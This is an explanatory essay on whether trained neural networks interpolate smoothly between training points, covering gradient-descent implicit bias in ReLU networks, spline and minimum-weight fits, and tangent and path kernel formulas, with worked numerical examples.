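# Are deep networks smooth interpolators? What gradient descent learns between, around and beyond its training points

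## What does it mean to say that a network interpolates smoothly?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns one or more numbers, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". We write the weights together as w and the output as f(x; w). Each setting of the weights defines one function, so *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes learning as the search for a good setting. Deep learning uses networks that apply many layers of simple operations in sequence.

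Deep networks often give good answers on inputs they were not trained on. A common explanation is that training fits a smooth function that passes through the training examples and fills in the space between them. This claim, smooth interpolation, is harder to test than it looks because "smooth" and "interpolation" each have several meanings. Under some of them the claim is true of every network, whatever its weights, and under others it could easily be false.

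### Weights, loss and gradient descent

Training starts from n examples, each an input x_i with a correct answer, or label, y_i. The loss measures how badly the current weights reproduce the labels. A usual choice is the mean squared error,

L(w) = (1/n) Σ (f(x_i; w) − y_i)²,

which is zero only when every prediction equals its label. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(w), lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss,

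w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step, and then repeats the move many times. Most training uses a stochastic version, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. Backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradient. It applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output back towards the input, so that one backward pass gives the derivative for every weight.

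Many networks have layers made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and returns the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input x, weight v and constant b, it returns max(0, vx + b).

A network with one such unit, f(x) = a·max(0, vx + b), is small enough to train by hand. Suppose the weights start at a = 1, v = 1 and b = 0, and the only example is x = 2 with label 3. The output is 2 and the loss is 1. Backpropagation starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is −2, and multiplies back through the operations to get −4 for a, −4 for v and −2 for b. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights become 1.2, 1.2 and 0.1, and the output at x = 2 becomes 1.2 × 2.5 = 3, which matches the label. The update also moves the output at x = 4 from 4 to 5.88, although there is no example there. Smooth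 interpolation is a claim about how fitting the examples changes the function everywhere else.

The graph of one ReLU is flat on one side of a kink and slopes in a straight line on the other. Adding ReLUs together or feeding one into another can create more kinks but never curves, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its graph consists of straight segments when there is one input and flat facets joined along creases when there are more. Conversely, as *Non-Uniqueness of Solutions in Neural Variational Methods* (2026) notes, a sufficiently deep ReLU network can represent any continuous piecewise linear function, and the depth needed grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs.

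This freedom includes very jagged functions. Suppose the examples are x = 0 and x = 1, both with label 0. A flat line fits them, and so does a function that is zero everywhere except for a spike at x = 0.5, 100 high and 0.02 wide. A network needs only three ReLUs to represent this spike, so if trained networks avoid spikes, the reason must lie in the training or the data.

### Three senses of "interpolation"

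In numerical analysis, interpolating means drawing a curve through given points. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) traces the word to the centuries-old problem of finding a polynomial that takes prescribed values at chosen points. In machine learning, the word refers only to matching the given points, not to the curve between them. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, say that an algorithm interpolates a sample when its loss on that sample is zero. A plainer name for this is exact fit, meaning that the model reproduces every training label. Shalizi's notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) includes an apology to readers whom a search engine has sent there for the curve-drawing sense.

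Exact fit drew attention because textbooks warned that a model with zero training error will usually predict poorly. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this warning with the everyday experience of people who train large networks, which often fit exactly and still predict well. These networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than they need to fit the data exactly. An exact fit fixes the function's values at the training points, but not its slopes there or its values anywhere else. For N points on a line, *Non-Uniqueness of Solutions in Neural Variational Methods* constructs a network with one layer of 2N units that matches any chosen values and slopes at those points, and *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants* (2026)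 extends the result to inputs of several dimensions.

Interpolation can also be defined geometrically, by where a new input lies relative to the training points. The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages. On a line, it is the interval from the smallest point to the largest; in a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction interpolation when the new input falls inside the hull and extrapolation when it falls outside, and they warn against confusing this with zero training loss. Their definition refers only to the data, so one could apply it without a network.

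Most people have a third meaning in mind, in which interpolation is a way of arriving at a prediction. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) describes it as a local process that places a new observation among past ones by simple means such as averaging or finding the nearest neighbour. This process fills in between known examples without any model of the rule that produced them.

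Even a simple method can interpolate in one of these senses but not in another. A straight line fitted to noisy points by least squares makes predictions inside the hull but may match none of the labels. The one-nearest-neighbour method copies the label of the closest training example, so it fits every label exactly (as long as no two examples share an input). It is as local as a method can be, and it works the same way inside and outside the hull. So a network's exact fit to its training data, the starting point for much of the recent theory, is no evidence that it fills in between examples.

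### Two senses of "smooth"

In *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) call smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term". It covers two ideas that matter here, which concern different properties of a function's graph.

One is bounded slope. The Lipschitz constant of a function over a region is the smallest number K for which

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ K · |x₁ − x₂|

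for every pair of inputs in the region: the steepest slope found anywhere. The corresponding quantity at a single input is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes there. (This is not the gradient that training uses, which tracks changes in the weights while the examples stay fixed.) The other idea is small curvature, which limits how quickly the slope itself changes, and calculus measures it with the second derivative. The function 1000x is very steep and has no curvature. The function |x| never has a slope above 1 in size, yet at zero the slope leaps from −1 to 1 and there is no second derivative.

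Like |x|, a ReLU network has bounded slopes and a second derivative that is zero along each straight piece and undefined at the kinks. One can still measure how much such a function bends by adding up the changes of slope at its kinks. Belkin and colleagues fitted functions to ten points on a line, first with 40 ReLUs and then with 4,000. They call the fitted function non-smooth because it is piecewise linear, and add that it appears smoother as the number of units grows. These descriptions are consistent because with more units the kinks can be many and slight, so the graph looks like a curve from a distance.

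Bounded slope is too weak a condition to be worth testing, because every ReLU network with finite weights meets it. Rosca and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz constant of two functions applied one after the other is at most the product of their separate constants, and that the common activation functions have a constant of 1. A network's Lipschitz constant is therefore finite, but it can be large. Ten layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 2 allow a slope of 1,024. Even the spike at x = 0.5, with its slope of 10,000, has a finite constant. A useful claim of smoothness therefore needs a limit on how steep the function can be, and the labels can help set it. Two examples a distance of 10 apart with labels 0 and 1 force an average slope of 0.1 between them. Compared with that average, a slope of 0.2 along the way is modest and a slope of 50 is steep.

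### The claim from 2017 to 2022

François Chollet's *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), an essay on the blog of the Keras software library, gave a popular version of the claim. He describes each layer as applying a simple geometric transformation to the data. Together, the layers gradually uncrumple the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface near which natural data is thought to lie. The transformation has to be differentiable for gradient descent to adjust the weights, so Chollet inferred that the mapping from inputs to outputs must be "smooth and continuous". He concluded that networks are capable only of "local generalization", adapting to situations very close to past data, and that they could not program or do anything else that needs reasoning. Coding models have since proved him wrong about programming, but that alone doesn't establish whether the geometric picture was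 wrong or only the conclusion he drew from it.

Differentiability is weak evidence that a network is smooth in its input. Gradient descent needs the loss to change gradually with the weights, but a function can allow this and still jump as its input changes. For example, w·s(x), where s jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, is differentiable in w but discontinuous in x. In a deep network, backpropagation also differentiates the inner layers with respect to their inputs, so those layers do need usable derivatives, but the derivatives can still be very large. Rosca and colleagues make the related argument that differentiability is a poor guide for a learner because it is a very local property.

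Hasson and colleagues, who are neuroscientists, saw a strength in what Chollet considered a limitation. They argued that brains and artificial networks both fit the world directly, without extracting its rules, and that this works because there are so many examples to learn from. Dense sampling widens what they call the interpolation zone until most new cases fall inside it. One of their examples is FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. It turns the 145,200 numbers of an image into a point in a 128-dimensional space, where it interpolates among faces it has already placed.

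*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a January 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, applied the argument to transformers, the type of network behind language models such as GPT-3. One heading offers the hypothesis that "transformers work by interpolation only". The post cites Hasson and colleagues and likens deep learning to compressing the data onto a lower-dimensional surface and then joining the points with straight pieces. It argues that because interpolation is local, no amount of data or parameters would let a network discover that a trend is y = x². The body of the post softens "only" to "mainly" and makes an exception for grokking, a late jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Others made similar claims about newer language models in 2025 and 2026.

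A commenter on the post objected that the claim is false if read literally, because no training set comes near to filling the space of possible inputs. If the network instead interpolates in a space it has learned, the commenter wrote, it is unclear whether the claim limits the network in any meaningful way. Any test of the claim has to address this objection. When a network can learn its own 128 dimensions, as FaceNet does, almost any correct answer can be described as lying "between" known ones.

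Learning theorists make a related but more careful claim. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, states as a guiding principle that a learner should choose the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly, according to some notion of smoothness. This is an inductive bias, a preference among functions that fit equally well. A learner needs one because most of the functions with which an overparameterised model can fit the data exactly predict badly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to presenting such a preference as an application of Occam's razor. They argue that classical theorems link accuracy on new data to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and that no comparable theorem links it to the smoothness or simplicity of one function within the class. Whether smooth functions predict well therefore depends partly on what the world is like, and whether gradient descent finds them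 is a separate question.

### Four predictions

To claim that trained networks interpolate smoothly is to make four predictions, which can fail separately. For example, the one-nearest-neighbour method depends only on nearby examples, but its output jumps wherever the closest example changes to one with a different label. A straight line fitted to a whole data set has no jumps, but moving an example at one end changes the prediction at the other.

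1. Slopes near and between the training points are modest. The yardstick is the slope that the labels require, the difference between two labels divided by the distance between their inputs. Input gradients many times steeper than that, at the examples or along the straight path from one example to another, would count against the claim, and so would a spike between two neighbours that share a label.

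2. Nearby examples determine a prediction. If somebody deletes or relabels the examples closest to an input and trains the network again, the answer at that input should change, and the same treatment of distant examples should leave it almost alone. The claim is in trouble if distant examples turn out to matter as much as close ones. Whoever runs the test has to fix the measure of distance beforehand. If "near" means whatever the network happens to treat alike, no result could count against the prediction.

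3. Small input changes cause small output changes. This asks for more than modest slopes at typical places, because it covers every direction in which an input can change, including one that somebody has searched for; a function of thousands of inputs can be nearly flat in most directions and very steep in one. The contrary observation is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the network's answer changes. A changed answer is not quite enough by itself, since a classifier reports whichever score is highest and two almost equal scores can swap places after a tiny nudge. A confident answer that turns into a different confident answer is much harder to reconcile with the claim.

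4. Accuracy is lost away from the data. Raginsky and Recht write the general form of a guarantee for new data as the error on the training data plus a term for how dissimilar the new data are. After an exact fit the training error is zero and only the dissimilarity remains. Such a guarantee allows large errors far from the data without requiring them. Smooth interpolation goes further and says that they will occur, because far from the data there are no neighbours to fill in between. A network that had seen y = x² only between −5 and 5 and continued the parabola correctly to 15 would contradict it, as would one that applied a rule correctly to inputs unlike any in its training set. "Away" needs a definition in each test, since a point can lie just outside the convex hull and still be close to an example, or well inside the hull and far from all of them. And failure far from the data is only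 weak support for the claim. A high-degree polynomial through the same points usually goes wildly wrong outside their range as well, and it is not a local method: every one of its predictions depends on all the points.

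## What curve does gradient descent draw through points on a line?

The four predictions are easiest to check in a network with one input and a single layer of ReLUs between the input and the output (a hidden layer). Mathematicians can work out almost exactly which function such a network learns. With m ReLUs it computes

f(x) = Σ c_i · max(0, a_i x + b_i) + d,

where a_i and b_i are the inner weights of unit i, c_i is its outer weight and d is a constant. Unit i puts a kink in the graph at x = −b_i/a_i, and the slope changes there by c_i|a_i|. Which of the many exact fits gradient descent reaches depends on how far the weights travel during training, and that depends largely on their size at the start.

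### How far the weights move

Suppose two weights act through their product, as a_i and c_i do, and fitting the data requires the product to rise by 1. If both start at 10, each has to rise by only 0.05, or 0.5%. If both start at 0.1, each has to grow to ten times its starting size.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, made this point general. They multiply a model's output by a factor α, arrange for the output to start at zero, and prove that over a fixed stretch of training the weights then move by an amount of order 1/α at most. When α is large, the model therefore behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights w₀,

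f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇_w f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

The right-hand side is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x. Chizat and colleagues call this lazy training. It is also known as the kernel regime, because the tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs computed from the network's weight gradients at each, stays fixed during training. In feature learning, also called the rich, active or adaptive regime, the weights move far enough to change that similarity. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) shows that the scale of the starting weights controls the transition between the two regimes in a family of linear networks simple enough to analyse completely. The paper also reports the same transition in experiments with non-linear networks of several layers.

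Results about the kernel regime are easier to prove, but they may have little bearing on networks in everyday use. When Chizat and colleagues pushed standard image-recognition networks into this regime, also called lazy training, accuracy fell until the networks did no better than some classical linear methods.

### Kinks that stay in place

In the kernel regime the inner weights barely change, so the kinks stay where the random starting weights put them, and training adjusts only how sharply the graph bends at each one. Among all the outer weights that fit the data, gradient descent reaches those closest to the starting ones, measured by the sum of squared changes. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019) showed in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* that if the outer weights start near zero, the fitted function minimizes ∫ f''(x)² dx, with a weighting that depends on x.

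Because the second derivative is squared, concentrated bending carries a larger penalty. If the slope changes by 2 evenly over a distance h, the penalty is (2/h)² × h = 4/h, which grows without limit as h shrinks towards a sharp corner. The curve with the smallest penalty therefore spreads its bending out. If the starting weights are uniformly distributed, this curve is the natural cubic spline, which is made of cubic polynomials, one for each gap between data points. Their slopes and second derivatives agree where they meet, and the second derivative is zero at both ends of the spline. Williams and colleagues fitted ten points from a square wave with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units, and the fits approached this spline as the number of units grew.

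Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, proved a version in which both layers train. The gap between the network and the spline shrinks like 1/√n for n units, so a hundred times as many units make it ten times smaller. They also corrected a minor error in the earlier formula for the weighting. In their version gradient descent minimises

∫ (g''(x) − f₀''(x))² / ζ(x) dx,

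where g is the fitted function, f₀ is the function that the network computed before training, and ζ(x) depends only on the distribution of the starting weights. A uniform distribution makes ζ constant across the data, provided the biases b_i range widely enough. Gaussian weights with unit variance make it proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², so that the same bend costs 25 times as much at x = 2 as at x = 0.

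The fitted curve thus depends on the distribution of starting weights, which is chosen independently of the data. Jin and Montúfar show that a suitable distribution can produce any desired curvature penalty. The penalty applies to the change in the function, so a network that starts out wiggly keeps its wiggles between the data points. The kernel regime favours a smooth correction to the initial function, so the result is smooth only if the network starts flat or nearly flat.

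### Kinks that move

When gradient descent also changes the inner weights, the kinks move along the line. Williams and colleagues found that if the steps are very small, c_i² − a_i² − b_i² stays constant for each unit, so the initial balance between the layers determines the unit's regime. Inner weights much larger than the outer ones give the kernel regime, and the reverse gives feature learning. In feature learning, kinks gather at data points where the current error is large and opposite in sign to the errors around it. The graph straightens between those points and tends towards a linear spline, which joins neighbouring data points with straight segments.

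In *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) trained a network of about 200 hidden units on five points, x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, with labels that alternated between 1 and 0. Each run used the same random starting weights, scaled by a single factor that varied between runs. The fitted curve was rounded for factors from 0.8 down to 0.2 and consisted of straight pieces at 0.1 and below. During training, the kinks moved and lined up while the loss hardly changed, and the loss fell only afterwards.

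Maennel and colleagues proved that, as the starting weights and step sizes shrink to zero, a network of any width ends at one of finitely many functions, which the data determine. For K points on a line, these functions have at most 2K + 1 kinks. The authors point out that this limit is more restrictive than practice. In the limit, if all the labels are positive and the inputs lie between −1 and 1, every active unit ends up pointing in the same direction, so the network can do no more than a single ReLU, which usually can't fit the data.

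### Why small weights mean little bending

Straight pieces also appear when one asks for the exact fit with the smallest weights. The question has practical interest because many people train with weight decay, a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, let the number of ReLUs grow without limit and define the cost of a function f as the smallest value of ½ Σ (a_i² + c_i²) with which a network can represent it. The constants b_i and d are free. They prove that the cost equals

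max( ∫ |f''(x)| dx , |f'(−∞) + f'(+∞)| ).

The integral measures total bending by adding up the sizes of all the changes in slope, so a slope that goes from 0 to 2 and back to 0 contributes 4. The other term adds the slopes at the far left and the far right.

The squared weights are linked to bending because a unit can be rescaled without changing the function, for example by doubling a_i and b_i while halving c_i. Rescaling preserves the size of the kink, |a_i c_i|, but changes the sum of squares. Half that sum, ½(a_i² + c_i²), is never less than |a_i c_i|, and equals it when a_i and c_i have the same size. For a kink of size 4, half the sum of squares is 4 with a = c = 2, but 8.5 with a = 1 and c = 4. When every unit is scaled to reach its minimum, adding over all the units gives the total bending, as long as no kinks cancel each other. The end slopes also matter because even a straight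 line needs nonzero weights to have a slope. The line 3x never bends, yet a ReLU network needs 3·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, −x) to produce it everywhere, and half the sum of squares is then at least 6.

The spike from the earlier example, with slopes of 10,000 and −10,000, has a total bending of 40,000, while the flat line through the same two points has none.

### Four points from a parabola

Suppose the examples are (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), all taken from y = x². The linear spline has slopes −1, 1 and 3. Its slope changes by 2 at each of its two kinks, so the total bending is 4. The end slopes sum to 2, so the penalty, which is the larger of these two numbers, is 4. No exact fit can have a lower penalty, because the slope has to average −1 over the first gap and 3 over the last, and getting from −1 to 3 takes a total change of at least 4. The parabola's total bending is 6, since its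 slope goes from −2 to 4 over the same stretch.

The linear spline is not the only function of cost 4, because the integral of |f''| is the same whether a bend is sharp or gradual. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, gives the complete list of smallest-weight fits. The rule compares the way the data bend at the two ends of each gap. If they bend upwards at one end and downwards at the other, the function has to be straight in between, and it also has to be straight in the first and last gaps and beyond them. If they bend upwards at both ends, any convex piecewise linear function will do, provided it stays below the straight segment and above the lines that continue the neighbouring segments into the gap. (When the data bend downwards at both ends, the picture turns upside down.)

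In the example only the middle gap, from 0 to 1, has any freedom. The segment on its left continues into it as −x and the segment on its right as 3x − 2, and these lines meet at x = 0.5, where both equal −0.5. At that input some function of cost 4 takes every value from −0.5 to 0.5. The lowest of them needs only two ReLUs,

f(x) = 3·max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x) − 0.5.

The curve passes through all four points with a single kink of size 4, and it is negative for much of the middle gap even though none of the labels are negative.

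| x | y = x² | Linear spline | All smallest-weight fits | Natural cubic spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10.8 |

The same ambiguity appears in training. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 units, using slight weight decay, and both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35 with different curves. The ambiguity arises because the penalty leaves out the biases. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) cites a 2023 theorem by Boursier and Flammarion that the smallest-weight fit on a line is unique when the penalty includes the biases.

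These curves do well on the four predictions. Hanin proves that no smallest-weight fit is steeper anywhere than the steepest segment between neighbouring data points, which here has a slope of 3. Moving x by 0.01 can therefore change the output by at most 0.03, and with only one input there is no other direction to search for a larger change. The cubic spline is slightly steeper, with a slope of 3.4 at x = 2. Raising the label at x = −1 from 1 to 2 tests whether nearby examples matter most. The linear spline then changes by 0.5 at x = −0.5 and not at all to the right of zero. The cubic spline changes by 0.4 at x = −0.5, by −0.075 at x = 0.5 and by 0.025 at x = 1.5, so the distant example has only a small influence.

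Both splines are also less accurate away from the data, as the claim requires. At x = 4 they are too low by more than 5. They extend in a straight line beyond the last point, and nothing in the bending penalty would make them continue a parabola. For the cubic spline, the straight line is only the standard extension, since Jin and Montúfar's one-dimensional theorem covers only the range of the data.

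### What the theorems need

The cubic-spline theorems require a very wide network whose inner weights hardly move. Strictly, Jin and Montúfar's result also holds only for labels with a suitable straight line subtracted, though they show that it approximately describes training on the original labels. The smallest-weight results require only about as many units as data points, but they describe a minimum without proving that gradient descent finds it. Hanin calls it "plausible but by no means obvious" that training with a fading weight decay would find it. According to Liang and colleagues' summary, Shevchenko and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2022 for extremely wide networks trained with weight decay and a little random noise in every update. As that noise shrinks to zero, the learned function becomes piecewise linear with at most three kinks between neighbouring inputs.

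Errors in the labels have a different effect from noise in the updates. Hanin shows that if m evenly spaced examples between 0 and 1 come from a function with Lipschitz constant L, every smallest-weight fit is within 2L/m of that function. This bound assumes the labels are correct. If errors make the labels of two points 0.01 apart differ by 0.5, any exact fit must have a slope of at least 50 somewhere between them, however small its weights.

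Much less of this holds for networks with several inputs. Savarese and colleagues considered averaging a function's curvature over the whole input space to measure the size of the weights it requires. They then showed that this cannot be right, because a combination of round bumps could fit any finite data set and score zero on this measure. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie and Soudry, 2019) gives the correct formula, which applies the Radon transform to a high-order derivative of f. The transform adds up a function over each flat slice through the space. The formula still measures bending, but across whole slices at once, so it is harder to tell what f does between two particular examples.

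In the feature-learning regime, Liang and colleagues extend the earlier noisy-training result to many inputs. The learned function consists of flat facets that meet along straight creases, and the data limit the number of creases, however wide the network is. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, study inputs that are all at right angles to one another. Starting from very small weights, gradient descent finds an exact fit whose sum of squared weights is within a constant factor of the minimum. It typically doesn't reach the minimum itself unless the number of units is exponential in the number of examples. They say the general question for networks with one hidden layer is largely open. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a complete answer for high-dimensional data under certain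 conditions, but only for networks of one or two units. There is even less evidence about deeper networks. Savarese and colleagues fitted their ten points with two, three and four hidden layers and got a function of minimum cost each time, but they call this example anecdotal.

The kernel regime is again more tractable. With suitably uniform starting weights, Jin and Montúfar show that a very wide network learns its initial function plus

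Σ λ_j ‖x − x_j‖³ + a linear term,

where x_j is the j-th training input, ‖x − x_j‖ is its distance from the new input x, and the coefficients λ_j follow from the labels. This is a polyharmonic spline, and with one input it reduces to the natural cubic spline. The formula has one term for each training example, but the terms grow with distance, so it does not by itself make nearby examples count most.

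## Can a trained network be written as a weighted sum of its training examples?

The polyharmonic spline has one term for each training example. A similar sum exists for almost any model trained by gradient descent in very small steps, whatever its width or number of layers. This is the strongest formal argument for calling networks interpolators, because it expresses every prediction as a comparison between the new input and the training inputs. The argument's weakness is that this comparison need not measure how close the inputs are to each other.

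### From a weight update to a sum over examples

If the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small, the weights move continuously, with dw/dt = −∇L(w), where t is training time. This is called gradient flow. The loss depends on the weights only through the predictions at the training inputs. Let L'_i be the rate at which the loss changes with the prediction at example i. For the mean squared error, L'_i = (2/n)(f(x_i) − y_i), which is negative when the prediction is too low. The chain rule then gives

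dw/dt = −Σ L'_i ∇_w f(x_i).

Each example pulls the weights in the direction that corrects its own prediction fastest, with a force proportional to L'_i. The output at any other input x changes at the rate ∇_w f(x) · dw/dt, so

df(x)/dt = −Σ L'_i K_t(x, x_i), where K_t(x, x_i) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x_i).

K_t is the tangent kernel at time t. When it is large and positive, the weight changes that raise the output at x_i also raise it at x. When it is zero, the example has no effect on x at that moment. Adding up all the changes until training stops at time T gives

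f_T(x) = f_0(x) − Σ ∫ L'_i K_t(x, x_i) dt,

where f_0 is the function that the network computed before training.

The one-ReLU network a·max(0, vx + b) from the first section illustrates the formula. Its weights started at a = 1, v = 1 and b = 0, and its only example was x = 2 with label 3. The gradient at these weights is (x, x, 1) for positive x, so the kernel is 2xx' + 1. The kernel equals 9 between the example and itself, and 17 between the example and x = 4. The example therefore moves the output at 4 almost twice as fast as the output at its own position. Since L' is −2, a step with learning rate 0.05 should raise the outputs at 2 and 4 by 0.9 and 1.7. They actually rose by 1 and 1.88, because the gradients changed during such a large step.

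### When the kernel stays fixed

If K_t never changes, it comes out of the integral and leaves one number per example, α_i = −∫ L'_i dt:

f(x) = f_0(x) + Σ α_i K(x, x_i).

Apart from the starting function f_0, this is a kernel machine, a model that compares a new input with each training input using a fixed similarity function, then takes a weighted sum of the results with fixed coefficients. After an exact fit, the coefficients satisfy n equations, one for each label, so one could usually solve for them without training. For the one-ReLU network with its kernel frozen, the single coefficient is 1/9. The output at x = 4 is then 4 + 17/9, or about 5.89, compared with 5.88 for the real network.

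Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced this analysis in 2018. According to Morel's summary in *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization* (2026), the tangent kernel stays close to its starting value when the network is extremely wide and its starting weights are suitably scaled. The splines of the kernel regime are examples of such kernel machines.

A kernel that stays fixed during training can still be a poor measure of how close two inputs are. For the model f(x) = wx, the gradient is x, so the kernel is xx' throughout training. At x = 1, a training point at 10 counts about nine times as much as one at 1.1 with the same error. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, work out this linear case for inputs of any dimension and note that dividing the kernel by the lengths of the two inputs gives the cosine of the angle between them. For one-dimensional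 inputs, this makes 1.1 and 10 equally similar to 1.

Fixed kernels are also a poor description of the networks people use. Chizat and colleagues found that image-recognition networks lost accuracy when pushed into the fixed-kernel regime. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) write that the best networks beat their fixed-kernel counterparts "by substantial margins". On some tasks, fixed kernels fail almost entirely (see the section on exact rules).

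In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) trained a three-layer ReLU network, 200 units wide, to tell 3s from 5s using 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They compared its outputs on new digits with two approximations. The first was a linear approximation around the starting weights, which amounts to keeping the kernel fixed. The second made a new linear approximation at every training step and added up the results, so its kernel could change. With small learning rates, the second approximation stayed very close to the real network, while the first had an error orders of magnitude larger. A sum over training examples can therefore describe a trained network accurately if the kernel is allowed to change during training.

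### Domingos's theorem

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, kept the moving kernel and still wrote the result in the standard form. He defined the path kernel as the tangent kernel added up over the whole of training,

K_path(x, x_i) = ∫ K_t(x, x_i) dt,

and proved that, as the learning rate shrinks to zero,

f_T(x) = Σ a_i K_path(x, x_i) + b.

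Here b is the starting function f_0(x), and a_i is the average of −L'_i over training, weighted by the tangent kernel. The theorem holds for any architecture, as long as the model and loss are differentiable. The proof multiplies and divides each term of the integrated formula above by the path kernel.

Domingos considers a deep network approximately equivalent to a kernel machine, a method that he says "simply memorizes the data" and predicts by measuring how similar a query is to the stored examples. On his account, the trained weights are a superposition of the training examples, each represented by its gradients, so the network can compare a query with all of them at once without storing them separately. He therefore doubted that deep learning discovers new representations of data, and argued that gradient descent only selects features from a space that the architecture has already fixed.

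Domingos also thought this explained why networks can fail quickly as a query moves away from the nearest training example, since kernel methods do so in high-dimensional spaces. But he points out in the same paper that the peaks of a sine wave are all close together in gradient space, however far apart they lie on the line. He counts this as an advantage because it lets a path kernel represent complicated functions. It also means that a query's distance from the training data in input space need not predict failure.

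### Is it really a kernel machine?

In an ordinary kernel machine the coefficients are the same for every query. In Domingos's theorem a_i depends on x, because the tangent kernel that weights the average depends on x. He acknowledges this in a remark but does not think it changes the interpretation. It does, because any function f can be written as Σ a_i(x) K(x, x_i) if the coefficients may vary with the query and the kernel is never zero, with a_i(x) = f(x) / (n K(x, x_i)). Anything the theorem shows about networks must therefore come from how the terms arose in training.

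The proof's division by the path kernel can also fail. Suppose that training lasts two units of time and that the tangent kernel between x and an example is 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second. If L' is −2 in the first unit and −1 in the second, the example has raised the output at x by 2 − 1 = 1. But its path kernel is 1 − 1 = 0, so no finite coefficient can reproduce that contribution.

Courtois and colleagues avoid both problems by leaving out the division. The coefficients in the integrated formula then depend on training time but not on the query, and they conclude that the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine at every moment. The finished network is the accumulated result of many different kernel machines. They also prove a version for ordinary gradient descent, with an error of the order of the sum of the squared learning rates.

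Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) removed that error in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. During a single step, the weights move in a straight line, in a direction set by the training gradients at the start of the step. The method therefore holds the training gradients at their starting values and averages the query's gradient along the line. In the one-ReLU network, the gradient at x = 4 averages (4.45, 4.4, 1.1) over the step, and the example's gradient at the start is (2, 2, 1). Their inner product is 18.8, which gives a rise of 0.05 × 2 × 18.8 = 1.88, exactly the rise in the network's output. When Bell and colleagues applied the method to an image network trained on MNIST, it matched the network's predictions closely with 200 evaluations per step but poorly with one.

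The exact result is again a sum of one kernel machine per training step. This sum reduces to a single kernel machine if the loss derivatives stay constant throughout training, and Bell and colleagues show that classifiers can meet this condition. A classifier usually ends with a softmax, which turns its scores into probabilities, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. If the network's output is defined as the log-probabilities, the derivative of the loss is always −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the softmax is counted as part of the loss instead, the derivatives change during training and the reduction fails, as it also does for squared error. So the same classifier, with the same predictions, can be a single kernel machine or not, depending on whether the softmax is counted as part of the network or the loss.

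Even the successful case is unusual, because the kernel represents an input differently depending on whether it is a training example or a query, and every example of a class has the same coefficient. The kernel therefore contains all the information about which examples matter for which query, and it can't be written down until the network has been trained.

Guo and colleagues extended Domingos's formula to the methods practitioners use: random batches, momentum, and the optimisers RMSprop and Adam. Their sums describe the network's output averaged over the random choice of batches. In a follow-up, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) add corrections for the curvature of the loss and the noise from small batches. Their assumptions exclude ReLU networks, though the experiment by Jeffares and colleagues suggests that step-by-step sums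 work for these too. Morel describes the result as a "trajectory-dependent interpolation of the training data".

### Which examples does the kernel treat as similar?

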